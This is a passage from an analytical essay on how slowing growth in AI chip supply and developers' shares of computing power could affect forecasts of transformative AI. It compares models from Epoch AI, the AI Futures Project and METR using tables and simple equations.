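A share can't exceed 100%, and competition will probably stop it well before that. If a developer's share grows by the same factor every year, the time left is:

years = ln(highest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(yearly growth in share)

The next table applies this to OpenAI's 11%, starting at the end of 2025. The first growth rate is OpenAI's pace in 2025, when its computing power roughly quadrupled and the world's tripled, and the second is Dean's.

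| Highest share OpenAI can reach | Share grows 1.33x a year | Share grows 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 7.8 years | 5.5 years |

Even if OpenAI eventually took every AI chip in the world, by 2033 its computing power could no longer grow faster than the world total. Several developers are trying to expand at once, which leaves a smaller share for each. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power between them, and their combined total grows 33% faster than the world's each year. They would have about 80% within five years.

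The two companies may be growing faster than that. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for them. If the world stock grew 2.6x that year, their combined share of it would have risen from about 17% to 27%. Their share can rise above a third only if they start taking more than a third of new chips.

The next table assumes that a developer's share of the world's stock rises while supply growth slows. World growth follows the gradual slowdown in the projections to 2035. The developer starts with 10% of the stock at the end of 2025, and its share grows by a factor of 1.33 a year until it reaches an assumed limit of 40%.

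| Year | Growth of the world stock | Developer's share at year end | Growth of the developer's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.6x | 13% | 3.5x |
| 2027 | 2.3x | 18% | 3.1x |
| 2028 | 2.1x | 24% | 2.8x |
| 2029 | 1.9x | 32% | 2.6x |
| 2030 | 1.8x | 40% | 2.3x |
| 2031 | 1.7x | 40% | 1.7x |
| 2032 | 1.7x | 40% | 1.7x |

Between 2030 and 2031, growth in the developer's computing power drops from 2.3x to 1.7x, although growth in the world's computing power hardly changes. A forecast based only on chip supply would miss this drop. It would also underestimate the developer's growth before then, since its computing power grows about 180-fold in five years while the world's grows 45-fold.

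Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the leading developers can no longer increase their share of AI chips, because the total stock would still grow. But for computing power to keep growing 4x a year, spending would have to roughly triple annually, even with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach over $9 trillion in 2029.

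### The largest data centres and training runs

Large models are easier to train at a single large site because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI tracks how the largest site has grown and what companies plan next.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
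| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Known plans fall short of that, doubling the record about every ten months from mid-2026. Epoch AI may not know of every project, but sites of that size take so long to build that few unknown ones are likely to open before 2028.

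Training compute depends on the number of chips, their speed, how well the software uses them and how long the run lasts. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* compares training systems from 2022, 2024 and 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s, and the essay forecast that OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. On these figures, the systems' total raw speed grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The number of chips grows about 2.1x a year and the speed of each chip about 1.7x.

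The total computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates 4 to 5x a year, though it has little data on leading models since early 2025. Growth estimates also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves out two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Including them would lower the recent growth rate to 3.3x a year and suggest that growth had slowed in 2018.

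A developer could keep enlarging its training runs for a while after growth in its total computing power slowed, by taking chips from other work. But that would leave fewer chips for research experiments and for generating training data, which also help to improve the next model. Dean expects the leading company in 2027 to use about 35% of its computing power for the experiments and 20% for generating data.

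### Biological anchors

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential model of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated the necessary training compute from four biological comparisons: the computation done by the human brain, the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, and the information in the human genome. The model then compares this requirement with what the largest project could buy:

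affordable training compute = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar

The computing power required also falls every year as algorithms improve. Cotra's best-guess settings gave a 46% chance that someone could afford enough computing power by 2050. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, revised to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra's model forecasts transformative AI decades later when its inputs assume slower growth. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced several of the inputs with the median forecasts of 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, from a 2022 tournament. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. By 2023, some of the tournament's near-term forecasts had already proved inaccurate.

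The model's dates are so sensitive to the growth rate because they lie far in the future. If transformative AI needed a billion times the computing power of today's largest training run, growth of 3x a year would reach that level in 19 years, while growth of 1.5x would take 51. The model also doesn't include chip factories, so a wafer shortage could affect its dates only through higher hardware prices. Cotra considered the hardware price forecasts more likely than the other estimates to be knowably wrong.

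### Models in which AI pays for its own chips

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates the growth of computing power instead of assuming it. In the model, investment buys computing power and better software, which let AI do more tasks. This automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that GATE, with its median settings, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034. The same post describes a similar, older model by Tom Davidson. It originally predicted AGI in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms.

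In a model with this feedback, a chip shortage in one year also reduces investment in chips the next year, because fewer chips mean less automation and therefore less income to invest. GATE could overstate this income because, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges, it assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task. GATE also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

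### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will be able to take over a leading developer's coding, and later all of its research. It measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency doubles when better algorithms let a developer train the same AI model with half the computing power. In the forecasting model, a developer uses chips for training, experiments and AI coders, so slower chip growth holds back progress in several ways.

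With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the version behind *AI 2027* to December 2031 in the December 2025 version. The AI Futures Project divides the delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
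| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year later |
| Other updated estimates | 1 year later |

Slower growth in computing power and staff together therefore explains about a fifth of the delay. Computing power alone would explain less.

Other assumptions can matter much more. The December version relied on the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the research organisation METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a professional an hour. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one assumption about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

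Partly for this reason, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. The simplest version of its forecast assumes that the speed-up beyond 1x doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates a 2x speed-up today, a doubling every five months, and a 20x speed-up when AI can replace all the programmers. The speed-up beyond 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

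That calculation doesn't use chip production as an input, so a slowdown would matter only if it made the doublings take longer. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the gradual slowdown, the developer's computing power still grows 2.8x in 2028, so most of the slowdown would come too late to affect that date. The project has not updated its projections of computing power since December 2025, and one co-author of the later update now expects more spending on AI than those projections assume.

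### Longer tasks need more computing power

The time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of time horizons by the same proportion.

Their argument starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Software improves through experiments, which need chips, and further improvements may get harder to find. After a short adjustment period, this gives:

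growth in software efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in computing power for experiments

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly improvements get harder. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to the developer's computing power. Past data suggest that time horizons rise as a fixed power of effective compute, so:

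growth in time horizon = constant × growth in computing power

These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x annual growth is 2x, and doubling takes twice as long. In OpenAI's data, computing power and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If computing power grew only 1.7x a year, as it does for the developer in 2031 above, time horizons would double about every 16 months instead of every seven.

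Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose with training compute roughly in a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

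If spending follows OpenAI's own forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the theory implies that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later on any path and more of the progress toward it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The seven-year figure depends on an assumption that favours long delays. The main model leaves out researchers, both human and AI, so software can't improve faster unless computing power grows faster. An appendix adds researchers, but the result stays the same only if growth in their number slows along with growth in chips. If AI greatly increased the amount of research work, the delay would be shorter.

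Time horizons also don't always follow computing power. The AI Futures Project notes that they have recently doubled about every four months, although OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in each of 2024 and 2025. Developers had begun to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The project expects this boost to fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget. The measure is uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's method and fits new statistical models to METR's 228 tasks.

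### A simpler model, with and without more chips

Thomas Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and doesn't use time horizons. Its central equation is:

yearly gain in software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is software efficiency and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and computing power helps, and β sets how quickly progress gets harder. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%.

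The median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa projects that computing power will grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and about 2x a year in the early 2030s, or roughly 300-fold by the end of 2032. This is between the 130-fold growth of the world stock in the gradual slowdown scenario and the 520-fold growth for the developer whose share rises to 40%.

In METR's model, the forecast date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder and how much extra capability is needed to automate more tasks. But METR used only one projection of computing power, so its sensitivity analysis doesn't show how a chip slowdown would change the date.

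The table gives rough estimates, from a simplified calculation, of when AI would be able to do 99% of research tasks if chip growth changed at the start of 2029. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, AI can do 37.5% of these tasks at the start of 2026, and effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold for it to reach 99%. The calculation also uses METR's assumptions that computing power initially grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x.

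| Growth in computing power from 2029 | Software keeps improving 5x a year | Software slows in proportion to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x a year | late 2031 | late 2031 |
| 1.7x a year | early 2032 | late 2033 |
| None | spring 2033 | never |

If software progress doesn't depend on chips, slowing to 1.7x causes a delay of only about six months. If it depends on them completely, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model, the delay is about two years. The actual delay is probably between these, since better ideas can come from both larger experiments and more research work. The calculation leaves out the speedup from automated research, which would make most of these dates earlier.

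### Does the yearly chance peak around 2030?

Slower growth in the 2030s leads to an argument that the chance of transformative AI arriving in any given year will peak around 2030 and then fall. The AI Futures Project makes a related point. When progress looks slower than expected, its forecasts spread over more years, partly because computing power and human labour grow more slowly in later years. The argument for a peak has four premises:

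1. AI becomes transformative at some level of effective compute, but nobody knows which.
2. The chance of passing that level in a year depends on how much effective compute grows that year.
3. Developers' computing power will grow much more slowly after about 2030.
4. Software progress won't speed up enough to make up for this.

The next table shows how large the effect is for the developer whose share rises to 40%. It measures progress in tenfold increases, so 0.5 means growth of about 3.2x. Software efficiency initially grows 3x a year, in line with *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which reports that the cost of developing a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about three each year.

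| Year | Growth in computing power | Tenfold increases in effective compute, steady software | Tenfold increases, software slows with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5x | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2028 | 2.8x | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 2030 | 2.3x | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2032 | 1.7x | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute, which combines chips and software, has a 10% chance of being enough for transformative AI if earlier increases were not. The yearly chance of reaching it would fall from about 10% in 2026 to 7% in 2032 if software progress kept its pace, or to 4% if it slowed along with chip growth.

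In this example the chance is highest in 2026, because growth is already slowing. A peak around 2030 also requires assuming that the level needed is probably well above today's. If the most likely level were 10,000 times that of late 2025, the developer would reach it in early 2030, provided software improved at a steady rate. The chance would then peak at about that time even without a chip slowdown. The slowdown mainly spreads the remaining chance over a longer period afterwards.

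In some forecasts, the annual chance of reaching an AI milestone eventually falls. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes one co-author's forecast of a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This implies a chance of about 23% a year until 2030 and, if it hasn't happened by then, 13% a year afterwards. General doubts about the model, rather than chips, probably account for part of the drop.

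### Can algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Better algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computing power used to train Meta's Llama 3, the next best downloadable model at the time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 240-fold in five years with no new chips.

The usual objection is that developers need chips to find these improvements. Some ideas work only at a large scale, so testing them takes large experiments. Epoch AI goes further in *AI in 2030*, arguing that algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers make use of more computing power. If so, software progress would slow along with chip growth, as in the last column of the table.

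The strongest challenge to a peak around 2030 is that AI could do most of a developer's research before chip growth slows. Software could then improve much faster with the hardware already installed. In 38% of simulations from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, AI improved its own research judgement so quickly that each doubling of research speed took less time than the last, with no extra chips. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so the developer still needed more computing power to maintain the pace.

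AI researchers also have to share the available chips. In METR's simulations where automation arrives by about 2030, human and AI researchers each have much less computing power than researchers do today. They could learn more from each experiment by designing it better, but they can't all run large training tests at once.

It is still hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The survey figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Both figures are for coding, which speeds up research less when experiments are the bottleneck.

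Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or governments slow it down. Kwa defines hitting a wall as a case where computing power and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better type of AI, and developers run out of useful ways to spend resources, so a chip slowdown alone would not qualify. "Any reasonable model" is too strong, because a model in which software depends almost entirely on chips could easily give a later date.

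### What current forecasts need from chips

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

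Patel's forecast assumes that automated research will produce a great deal of progress in a single year, so it depends far less on chip growth in the 2030s than a forecast based on steady scaling does. A shortage of memory or wafers in 2027 or 2028 could still delay that progress if AI researchers needed more chips for their experiments than the developers had.

Patel's change of mind was mainly about what AI can learn to do rather than hardware. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. If those abilities are hard to add, more chips might not help much.

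Ege Erdil, who has also written about explosive growth from AI, expects transformative AI later than Kokotajlo does. In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

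Chip growth in the 2030s matters much more in a forecast with a median of 2040, such as Erdil's. In the gradual slowdown scenario, the world has about 550 times as much AI computing power in 2035 as in 2025. Erdil's median would then imply that this increase, combined with ten years of software improvements, was probably not enough for full automation.

If Erdil's two figures are treated as forecasts of the same event, they also imply a falling yearly chance, from about 10% a year until 2029 to 4% a year from then until 2040. But full automation is probably harder to achieve than AI that outperforms experts, since it includes physical work. The chance of full automation before 2029 should then be below 20%, which would make the fall smaller.
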